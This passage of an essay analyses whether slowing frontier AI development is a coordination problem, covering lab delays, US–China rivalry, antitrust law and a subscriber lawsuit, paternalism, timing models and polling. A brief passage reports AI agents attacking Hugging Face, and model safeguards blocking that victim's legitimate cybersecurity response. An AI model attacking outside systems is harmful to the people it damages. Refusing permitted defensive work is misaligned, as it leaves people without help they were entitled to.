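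Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed, and neither collapsed. This counts against a popular claim, reported in July by Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". How long a company can delay depends on the size of its lead. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay gave up half of that lead.

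A law's effect on a company also depends on how much the company has shown it will do alone. A compulsory 14-day wait would be redundant for Anthropic, which already waits that long. A longer wait that Anthropic wants only if its rivals wait too would be a coordinating limit, and a halt that it wouldn't want on any terms would be an overriding one. So the kind of limit a waiting period imposes may depend on its length.

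The effects of a 14-day wait are a poor guide to those of a 90-day wait. Suppose a company trains four frontier models a year. With a 14-day rule, it goes without its newest model for 56 days a year. If the newest model doubles the speed of research and older ones are no help, the company loses at most 28 days of research a year. With a 90-day rule, it goes without its newest model for 360 days, almost the whole year. Häggström is scornful of the shorter wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI is building its own successors, in which case the 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

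Countries can also slow down alone, within limits. Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. Much of that learning comes from distillation, which means training on the American models' answers. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

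In the comments on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Carl Shulman objected that a unilateral pause by the leading country would narrow its lead and leave everybody less time to be careful when it matters most. Another commenter, Larks, replied that the follower might slow down too, because it was copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman saw some truth in that but still expected the gap to shrink. Judging by ChinaTalk's estimates, Larks's reply seems stronger if the leader delays releases than if it slows research.

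### Reasons to misstate a preference

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches warns against reading too much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. But investors evidently did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster.

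In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and warned that such measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Outsiders can't easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original starting date. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus is more likely to have legal consequences than one in an essay.

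Companies can also benefit from appearing cautious. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy the practices. He is proud of this, but it also shows that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit talented staff, which would give it reason to sound worried even if it wasn't.

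By October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". Amodei has been consistent, having asked the Senate for regulation in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller.

Even if the accusation is true and Anthropic wants a law because it would keep out new competitors, Anthropic still wants the law, so the law does not override its wishes. The objection would be to the law's effect on outsiders, as with Schelling's price-fixing ring. The conclusion would change if a company were dishonestly praising a limit it expected never to face. This became easier to suspect after Trump rejected a slowdown, because a chief executive could then support a limit with little risk of getting one.

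The anonymous signatories of the employees' letter are harder to suspect of self-interest. More than a fifth of those on the first day's list withheld their names, so they could gain no public credit from signing. They may have had shares in their employers, but so did colleagues who didn't sign, so shares alone don't explain why they signed.

### The likely holdouts

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as favouring regulation because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Some of the unwilling would welcome a general limit but want to be exempt from it themselves. Others oppose the limit itself, and only they are holdouts. To tell the two groups apart, we have to look at what they object to.

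Among the companies' leaders, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta most clearly appears not to want a common limit on AI development. He implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He did not say that he wanted to slow down but was afraid to, as someone trapped in a race would. He seems to object to a common rule more than to caution. A law requiring only the delays Meta would make anyway would not change what it does. A stricter law would override Meta's choice, and would have to be justified by harm to other people or by Meta's own good.

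President Trump has made two kinds of objection to limiting AI, and they imply different games. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and quotes his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Those are objections to unilateral restraint. A president who held only that view might welcome a treaty that reliably stopped China too. But Trump also called the fear of AI a "hoax". If he means that, he has no reason to give up the benefits of AI for a treaty, even one that China kept, and a joint limit would override his preference.

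He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. They probably never have, but a limit on all of them needn't bankrupt any of them. It might only stop each from taking business from the others, and Mill's factory hands might have wanted a legal limit on working hours for a similar reason.

Congress can bind American companies, but nobody can impose a treaty on the United States. If the country really is a holdout, it won't sign, so whether a state can be persuaded matters more than whether overriding it would be justified. The American position may not be as fixed as Trump's remarks suggest. Amodei notes that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

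The Chinese response was hostile, but mostly to the terms. The state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. Objecting to exclusion doesn't clearly mean that China refuses to take part. Amodei wants the United States to slow down while chip controls and stronger security keep China behind. China might prefer an all-out race to this deal, but still prefer a slowdown without those controls to a race.

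The commentator in The New Indian Express connects this to the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. He reads the model as showing that the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting off its supply of chips does not stop it. He therefore thinks Amodei should have written more than one sentence about sharing accident information with Beijing, and fewer than three paragraphs about chips.

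In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania finds it puzzling that a state so willing to suppress potential harms is not trying to slow AI. His example of that willingness is the Chinese version of a trailer for *Grand Theft Auto 6*, which blurs out smoking and dancing. China's leaders may doubt that AI is dangerous, in which case a joint limit would go against their judgment unless they changed their minds. Or they may see little point in restraint by the country in second place.

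Lifland proposes that America pause its AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This would test China's preference far better than exchanging statements would. But America would lose some of its lead if China kept racing, which was Shulman's worry about acting first.

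Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a different concern. An open letter in July defended the tradition of learning from and building on other people's technology. Willison records that Anthropic did not sign it and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but insisted it had never asked for a ban on open models. This dispute is about copying and publishing, so it doesn't show whether these developers want frontier development to slow down. Some clearly think openness and pacing are compatible. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the employees' letter came days after the same companies championed open models.

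A speed limit on frontier models would not at first constrain a developer that is well behind the frontier, and it might even help that developer by giving it time to catch up. A rule against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, by contrast, would be third-party protection, whatever the developer wants. Nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them, and the rule's purpose would be to stop some of those people from harming others.

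### Whether the racers simply disagree

The racers may simply be doing what they think best, and might do much the same if they had no rivals. Matthew Barnett makes this case in another comment under Sharpe's essay, which calls the race a coordination problem. Barnett says an AI company cannot pass the danger of extinction on to others, as a factory passes its pollution to people downstream, because its own founders and investors would die too. He thinks the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical treatments, will also reach nearly everybody, whoever builds the AI. On this view, each company weighs roughly the same costs and benefits as society does. If companies go at different speeds, it is because they disagree about how large the danger is or how much growth matters.

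Barnett draws on a paper by the economist Chad Jones, in which it is best to stop when the gain from further growth no longer justifies the added chance of extinction. In the version Barnett describes, a single planner makes the choice. A model with only one decision-maker can't include a coordination failure, so we can't use it to judge whether the real race is one.

A small example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose two rival companies agree that whenever one of them speeds up, each gains 2 from earlier benefits and loses 3 from extra danger. In the second row of the table, the faster company also takes customers worth 4 from its rival.

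| | Both hold back | Speed up alone | Both speed up | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and dangers fall equally on both | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| The faster company also takes 4 from the slower | 0 | 3 | −2 | −5 |

In the first row, speeding up makes a company worse off by 1 whatever its rival does. It would hold back even if its rival didn't, and Barnett would be right that there is no trap. In the second row, the shared danger is the same and both companies still agree about it, but each does better by speeding up, as it would with any private prize above 1. A shared danger doesn't prevent a prisoner's dilemma unless the benefits are shared almost as evenly, and so far they haven't been. Anthropic probably lost billions by letting OpenAI go first in 2022.

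Disagreement about the danger still matters. If one of the two companies thinks the danger is only −1, it sees each burst of speed as a gain of 1 for everybody. It therefore prefers a joint race, worth 2, to joint restraint, worth 0, and becomes a holdout. If each of five racers had an independent 20% chance of thinking this way, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. The least worried company could then set a pace that the others felt they had to match.

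A more pointed version of Barnett's doubt is that if Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk chiefly wanted a joint slowdown, it is odd that they haven't arranged one. All four have warned that AI could be catastrophic, and they are rich, well connected and able to contact one another. Outside constraints partly explain why they haven't. They depend on investors who expect growth, competition law discourages rivals from making such agreements, and none of them can speak for China. But in September they endorsed the same essay within nine hours. Eleven weeks later, Amodei announced a 14-day waiting period for Anthropic alone. The companies' public statements are consistent with either serious obstacles to a joint slowdown or a fairly weak wish for one.

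OpenAI's pauses support Barnett more than they support his opponents. The company stopped when it found something alarming in its own models, without first asking whether Google had stopped. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to think AI unsafe is likewise not conditional on competitors stopping. The employees' testimony supports Barnett's opponents, since the signatories say that competition keeps their companies from slowing down, and they are in a good position to know.

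Both explanations can be true, because they may apply to different limits. The companies' refusal to pause seems to come mostly from what they believe about the danger and the benefits. But several of them say they want to slow down a little, and the fact that they haven't looks more like a coordination failure.

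## Customers and the public, who are outside the agreement

Companies that compete on price are in a prisoner's dilemma too. Each would earn more if all of them charged more, but a company that raised its price alone would lose its customers. Governments rarely help them solve this problem, and competition law usually forbids them from agreeing on prices, because customers benefit from the competition. A limit on a race can therefore be what every competitor wants and still be wrong, because it can harm people outside the agreement.

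### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose two companies sell the same monthly software subscription, which costs them $10 per customer to provide. Sixty people would pay up to $40 a month for it, and forty others would pay up to $20. Each company charges either $18 or $30. If their prices are equal, they split the customers evenly; otherwise, the cheaper company gets them all. A buyer's gain is the most he would pay minus the price he pays.

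| | Each seller's monthly profit | All buyers' gains together |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $18 | $400 | $1,400 |
| Both charge $30 | $600 | $600 |
| One charges $18, the other $30 | $800 for the cheaper, $0 for the dearer | $1,400 |

Each seller does better by charging $18 whatever the other does, so both charge $18 and earn $400 each, although they could earn $600 each if both charged $30. An agreement to charge $30 gives the two sellers another $400 between them and costs the buyers $800. The other $400 that the buyers lose benefits no one, because forty people go without something that they value at $20 and that costs $10 to provide.

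A law fixing the price at $30 would be a coordinating limit for the sellers, like the rules of Schelling's price-fixing ring, but that is no reason for anyone else to support it.

Now suppose each subscription also causes an average of $15 a month in harm to people who don't use the product. At $30 the companies have forty fewer customers, so the agreement prevents $600 of harm a month. Everyone together is then $200 better off, although the buyers still lose. If the harm is only $5 per subscription, the agreement prevents $200 of it, and everyone together is $200 worse off.

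The sellers' profits are the same in both cases, so they would want the agreement equally. Their support therefore doesn't show whether the public should want it. AI companies are a little different, because a catastrophe would hurt the people who run them, and some of their wish to slow down may reflect real danger. But slowing down could also save them money. An outsider who sees only that they all want to slow down can't tell how much each reason contributes.

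### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without further inquiry into their effects. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

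A pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output, since the companies would agree to improve their products more slowly. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save the agreement if a court treated it as *per se* illegal. The firm thinks a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company chose its own schedule.

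In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. Even under the rule of reason, then, courts may leave out the harm to others that reversed the conclusion in the example of the two sellers.

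One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) welcomes this. The expert argues that competition agencies lack the authority and expertise to trade off competition against safety, and that if they did so for AI, other groups would ask for the same treatment for their own social goals. On this view, someone other than an antitrust court should weigh the danger.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Courts judge the joint research ventures it covers by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture risk paying only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. However, the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members may research on their own, which is what a pacing agreement would do.

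The law leaves room for other kinds of restraint and cooperation.

| What rival companies do | Likely treatment under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each slows down by its own decision, after watching the others | Lawful, if there is no agreement |
| They share technical information about threats and weaknesses | Usually lawful |
| They do safety research together | Rule of reason |
| They agree to limit the pace of development | Possibly illegal *per se* |
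| They ask Congress together for a speed limit | Lawful lobbying, even if the limit would reduce competition |
| They obey a speed limit that Congress has passed | Lawful, since Congress made the decision |

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model might stay within the law, since they could reach joint pacing without an agreement. Economists explain some high prices in the same way. But the firms could also get stuck in a joint race, and the obvious way out is to talk to each other, which might break the law.

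### The waiver Amodei asked for

Amodei wrote in September that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

The waiver's scope would depend on what the companies could discuss and whether they could act on those discussions. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and argues that companies already have more room for safety work than the debate suggests. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by 7 October the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, a much bigger request than permission to talk.

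Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded within days. Speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing.

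Other officials were sceptical but less hostile. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier company with a concern would get a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes two former officials. Lina Khan thought existing law could deal with dangerous products, and Jonathan Kanter said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe.

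Kanter in effect denies that there is a coordination failure. He may be right about defects that customers can see, because a company with a reputation for unsafe products will lose business. Customers are much less likely to notice if a company uses an untested model to build the next one, and the company may even win business by doing so.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said no waiver was needed. OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without one. But those talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a wider agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, since they were talking about different activities.

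Congress has considered something narrower than Amodei's waiver. In August, before his essay appeared, Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discussed a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring companies that work together on security risks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Permission to share warnings about dangerous models would not allow the companies to agree on a slower pace. Bloomberg's source said that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) described it in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December.

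In mid-November most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts still opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the experts, so this is only a rough sample of expert opinion. Their request for guidance is reasonable, because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, as the blog post *The “Safety” Cartel* recounts, and had not replaced them when the post appeared. A company that asked a lawyer which safety agreements were allowed would have had less guidance than two years earlier.

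Guidance would not fully protect the companies either, because private citizens can sue under the Sherman Act. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all the other paying subscribers in the country.

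Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers don't mind if each company slows down on its own, but object to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, however, competition prevents them from slowing down individually. The employees' July letter described this problem, but the subscribers cite the letter as evidence of a conspiracy.

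The suit faces at least two difficulties. First, several executives praising an essay on the same day is not obviously an agreement to do anything, and Google and Anthropic have kept releasing models. Second, the subscribers may have to show what they lost. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims in a different case, about Google's search engine, because they had no evidence that better search engines would have existed without Google's conduct. AI subscribers might similarly have to show that they would have had better models sooner.

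### The cartel objection

Critics with quite different politics accuse the companies of using safety as cover for a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes Sacks telling them to stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the Washington Monthly, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also offers a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

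The American Conservative gives the most direct account of how the companies would profit. Racing at the frontier keeps AI companies unprofitable because training requires enormous spending. If they all slowed down, each could spend less and keep its customers, without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake it. The two sellers would benefit in the same way if they agreed to stop undercutting each other.

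The magazine compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that American railway cartels once lobbied for. Public rates made it easy to spot a railway that was cheating on the cartel by secretly giving customers a discount. Evaluators could likewise catch a company that was secretly improving its product faster than the others. The comparison is good because the inspections that make a safety agreement trustworthy would work just as well for a cartel, but it doesn't show which of the two the companies are trying to create.

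Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) focuses on rivals outside the agreement. Anthropic has accepted evaluators voluntarily and wants governments to require them of its competitors. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company that has already taken on a burden gains an advantage when its competitors have to bear it too. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation, or $200 million a year. That expense would ruin a start-up with annual sales of $100 million.

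The article in Il Foglio also uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they could sell more illegally. Yandle argued that regulation often needs such a coalition. The article claims that Amodei is both the preacher and the bootlegger.

One reply is that a safety agreement might benefit outsiders, whereas price-fixing only takes money from customers. If AI is dangerous, slower development gives customers and everybody else a better chance of avoiding a disaster, which could easily be worth more to them than having a better chatbot a few months earlier. The companies' profit from the agreement is then not an objection to it.

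The reply is strong if the danger is large, but it justifies only an agreement that reduces the danger. If the companies took turns releasing models, each would have the newest product on the market for a few months while all of them kept building more capable systems in private. Customers would lose some competition, and the public might be no safer. Il Foglio mentions reports that the companies were discussing an informal agreement to stagger releases, which is a good reason to ask what a proposed agreement restricts. A waiting period before companies use new models for research looks less suspicious, since they could still sell those models immediately and cut their prices, though it would probably delay later models.

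Another reply is that public bodies could decide the terms. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". His objection wouldn't apply to a law that Congress wrote in public, which also wouldn't need the waiver. Unlike the companies' directors, legislators answer to voters, including those who use AI and those who fear it.

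Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes two ways in which public bodies might do this. Representative Lori Trahan wants to change the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on model testing and auditing, so that officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years. Under her proposal, inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, and a chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both, a restriction that an established company hoping for a cartel would be unlikely to request.

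Public bodies can still end up serving the industry. Townhall's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape AI laws in New York and Illinois, and those laws may become models for federal ones. Companies normally help shape legislation, and these two know more about the technology than most legislators, but their involvement means that a law passed by Congress can still have the cartel problem.

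Legislators can reduce the problem in how they write the rules. California's law, for example, requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, so small start-ups avoid that cost. Legislators can also keep antitrust law fully in force, which would answer the half of Ferguson's objection that concerns the exemption. If Congress limits the pace of development, companies don't need to negotiate a limit among themselves, and they would still have to compete on price, reliability and safety.

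### When a limit is paternalistic towards users

A defender of slower releases might tell the four subscribers that the delay is for their own good. On that justification, the limit would be impure paternalism, like a ban on making cigarettes. Suppose a model gives medical advice that is seriously wrong one time in fifty. The developer says so clearly, and people use the model anyway because they can't afford a doctor. If a law forbade the company to offer the advice, solely to protect those people, it would be paternalistic towards them.

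The case changes if the developer hides the error rate, because users then haven't accepted the risk. Stopping the sale until they know about it is soft paternalism at most. The case also changes if the users are doctors who pass the advice on to patients, because the patients haven't accepted the risk.

The main dangers behind proposals to slow AI resemble those facing the patients more than those facing the users. If a swarm of AI agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears, it would also harm people who have never used a chatbot, because they too depend on banks and hospitals. Nobody asked them whether they accepted the danger.

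Subscribers don't really accept this danger by paying, either. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of lung cancer, but a subscriber who cancels is almost exactly as exposed to a runaway AI system as before, because his $20 or so a month makes no noticeable difference to what the company builds. People don't choose a risk if they would face it whatever they chose. So a limit meant to prevent a general catastrophe protects even most of the company's own customers as third parties.

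A defender of a rule that mainly protects users from themselves could abuse this reasoning by citing a tiny danger to the public. Suppose the rule deprives users of something they value at $100 million, net of the risks they see to themselves, and prevents $10 million of harm to other people. It is worth having only if officials add at least $90 million for risks they think users have underestimated, so the case for it depends on paternalism. If it prevented $300 million of harm to other people, it would be worth having without that adjustment.

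Rules that protect third parties can also hurt them. According to The American Conservative, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because the models' safeguards blocked cybersecurity work. It used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. Safeguards meant to protect people from hacking therefore hindered a victim's response to it. A better access rule might have allowed verified defenders to use the models.

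Customers may have a coordination failure of their own. A freelance programmer might pay for every new model because other freelancers do, but might be happier if the models changed once a year. For her, a slowdown would be a coordinating limit. Another customer might want the fastest possible progress regardless of what others have. Sales figures can't distinguish the two, for the same reason that a hockey player's choice to play without a helmet doesn't show whether he would vote to make helmets mandatory.

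### People who cannot wait

Some people would lose much more from a delay than the value of a subscription. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people would die because of a one-year delay. Those people are outside a pacing agreement, just like the people it would save from a catastrophe.

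The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers their interests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is old age and disease. For the sake of argument, he counts only the interests of people now alive and supposes that they have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If all goes well, new medicine would keep their annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them an average of about 1,400 years.

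If the alternative is never to build superintelligence, the gamble lengthens the average life as long as 1,400 × (1 − *p*) is more than 40, where *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any *p* below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people propose never building it, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Waiting helps people now alive if safety research lowers the risk fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime, roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year. The next table shows how long to wait to maximise the average number of years that people now alive can expect to live. The calculation is simplified and is not Bostrom's own, though it uses the same 1,400 years.

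| How much of the remaining risk a year's research removes | If the risk today is 5% | If the risk today is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Don't wait | Don't wait |
| 10% | Don't wait | 11 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 4 years |

The longer waits are slightly too long, because people now alive would get older and die at a higher rate. But the table shows that a delay of several years can benefit people now alive, even if everyone who survives it would gain more than a thousand years of life. A higher risk alone isn't enough to justify waiting. If research removes only 2% of the remaining risk each year, more people die because of the wait than are saved by it, at either level of risk. A supporter of a pause therefore has to explain what researchers would do with the time.

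Bostrom's models also allow for discounting of the future, differences in the quality of life, and the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. He finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists, then pause briefly before using it fully. This is an argument against stopping early, but not against all limits. A compulsory wait between training a powerful model and putting it to work is somewhat like the pause he describes.

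He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, push development into military projects, let some countries cheat, require oppressive surveillance, or become permanent. Supporters of a pause can answer that several of these describe a pause that failed, and that governments control nuclear material without a world dictatorship. These replies have some merit, but anyone choosing a policy has to consider the pause that governments would actually carry out, including the chance that they would do it badly.

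A deeper problem with the surgical comparison is that patients can refuse surgery if they dislike the odds, whereas nobody could opt out of a failed superintelligence. By the calculation, someone with 40 years left should accept even a 96% risk of extinction, because a 4% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 56 years on average. Many people in that position would surely refuse. A developer that raced ahead anyway, on the grounds that the gamble was good for them, would be overriding their judgment of their own interests, which comes close to paternalism in favour of speed.

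The calculation also leaves out people who have not been born. Anyone who gives future generations much weight will accept a longer delay, because waiting harms those generations little, while extinction would prevent them from existing. People who care mainly about the living will be less willing to wait, particularly for the sake of the old and the sick. When companies agree on a pace, they choose between the interests of the living and those of future generations, even if they don't intend to. This is another reason not to leave the terms to the companies.

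### What the public wants

Surveys show that many Americans would accept slower AI development, though they provide little information about what people would want in return. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked about 3,000 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% preferred to keep the rules and 9% preferred speed.

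That question offers a choice between safety and speed and doesn't mention losing to China. People willing to give up some speed for safety might answer differently if they thought another country would take the lead.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI that surpasses humans. 64% thought nobody should develop such systems, either ever or until they are proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. The question was whether the technology should exist, and someone who said no might have meant that every country should stop, or that America should stop first.

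Voters in the November 2026 midterm elections seem to have cared about the subject. Lau and colleagues report that more than half told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combines two issues, and it doesn't distinguish voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills from those afraid of superintelligence or those who wanted more AI and more data centres.

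None of these questions tests for a conditional preference. To find one, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether their country should slow down if others did not, and whether it should slow down if every leading country did and inspectors could verify it. If 45% said yes to the first question and 70% to the second, at least 25% would want a slowdown only as part of a common agreement.

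## How far actual AI proposals rest on ending a race

People who formally propose limits on AI usually give their reasons, whereas opinion polls seldom show why people would accept slower AI. Five limits proposed between 2023 and 2026 range from a worldwide halt to an order about which models customers could use. The reasons given for them can be sorted by aim into ending a race, protecting third parties and protecting people from their own choices. The conditions for lifting a limit are also a good clue to its purpose, because a limit meant to end a race should lift when the competitors no longer threaten one another, while a safety rule should lift when the danger has passed.

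### What the five limits require

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said that every key developer should take part, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. It also said that developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

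Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. He may still have sincerely wanted a pause, but only if everybody joined.

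The same institute organised the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They name no companies or countries, so the prohibition would bind everyone.

The temporary halt in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until comprehensive federal regulations were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence is stricter than the prohibition in the October statement, which could be lifted under stated conditions.

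In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, ban some kinds of research and track AI chips. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risks.

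Amodei's five principles of November 2026 would bind only companies at or near the frontier. Besides the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, they include mandatory tests, embedded evaluators, and a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally. The last principle sets capability thresholds and would bar companies from training or deploying a model that crossed one unless safety and security had improved to match. Regulators could therefore stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026) calls this "something close to a license to train" in the two-part newsletter post *AI*.

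The limit on customers took effect in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, write that the department cited national security risks and that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. The order bound Anthropic directly and its customers indirectly. Because officials and the company settled the matter privately, outsiders can't tell what condition Anthropic had to meet.

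### The stated reasons

The table gives a short phrase for each kind of reason. The phrase for the Commerce Department's order is Ramzanali and Lenhart's description of its grounds.

| Limit | Ending a race | Protecting third parties | Protecting people from their own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | "out-of-control race" | "profound risks to society and humanity" | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | None | "safely and controllably" | None |
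| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | "lack of trust between parties" | "the risk of human extinction" | None |
| Amodei's five principles, 2026 | "race to the bottom" | "carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon" | "ill-advised", at most |
| Commerce Department's order, 2026 | None | "national security risks" | None |

Danger to other people appears in every row. Rivalry appears in three, and it does a different job in each.

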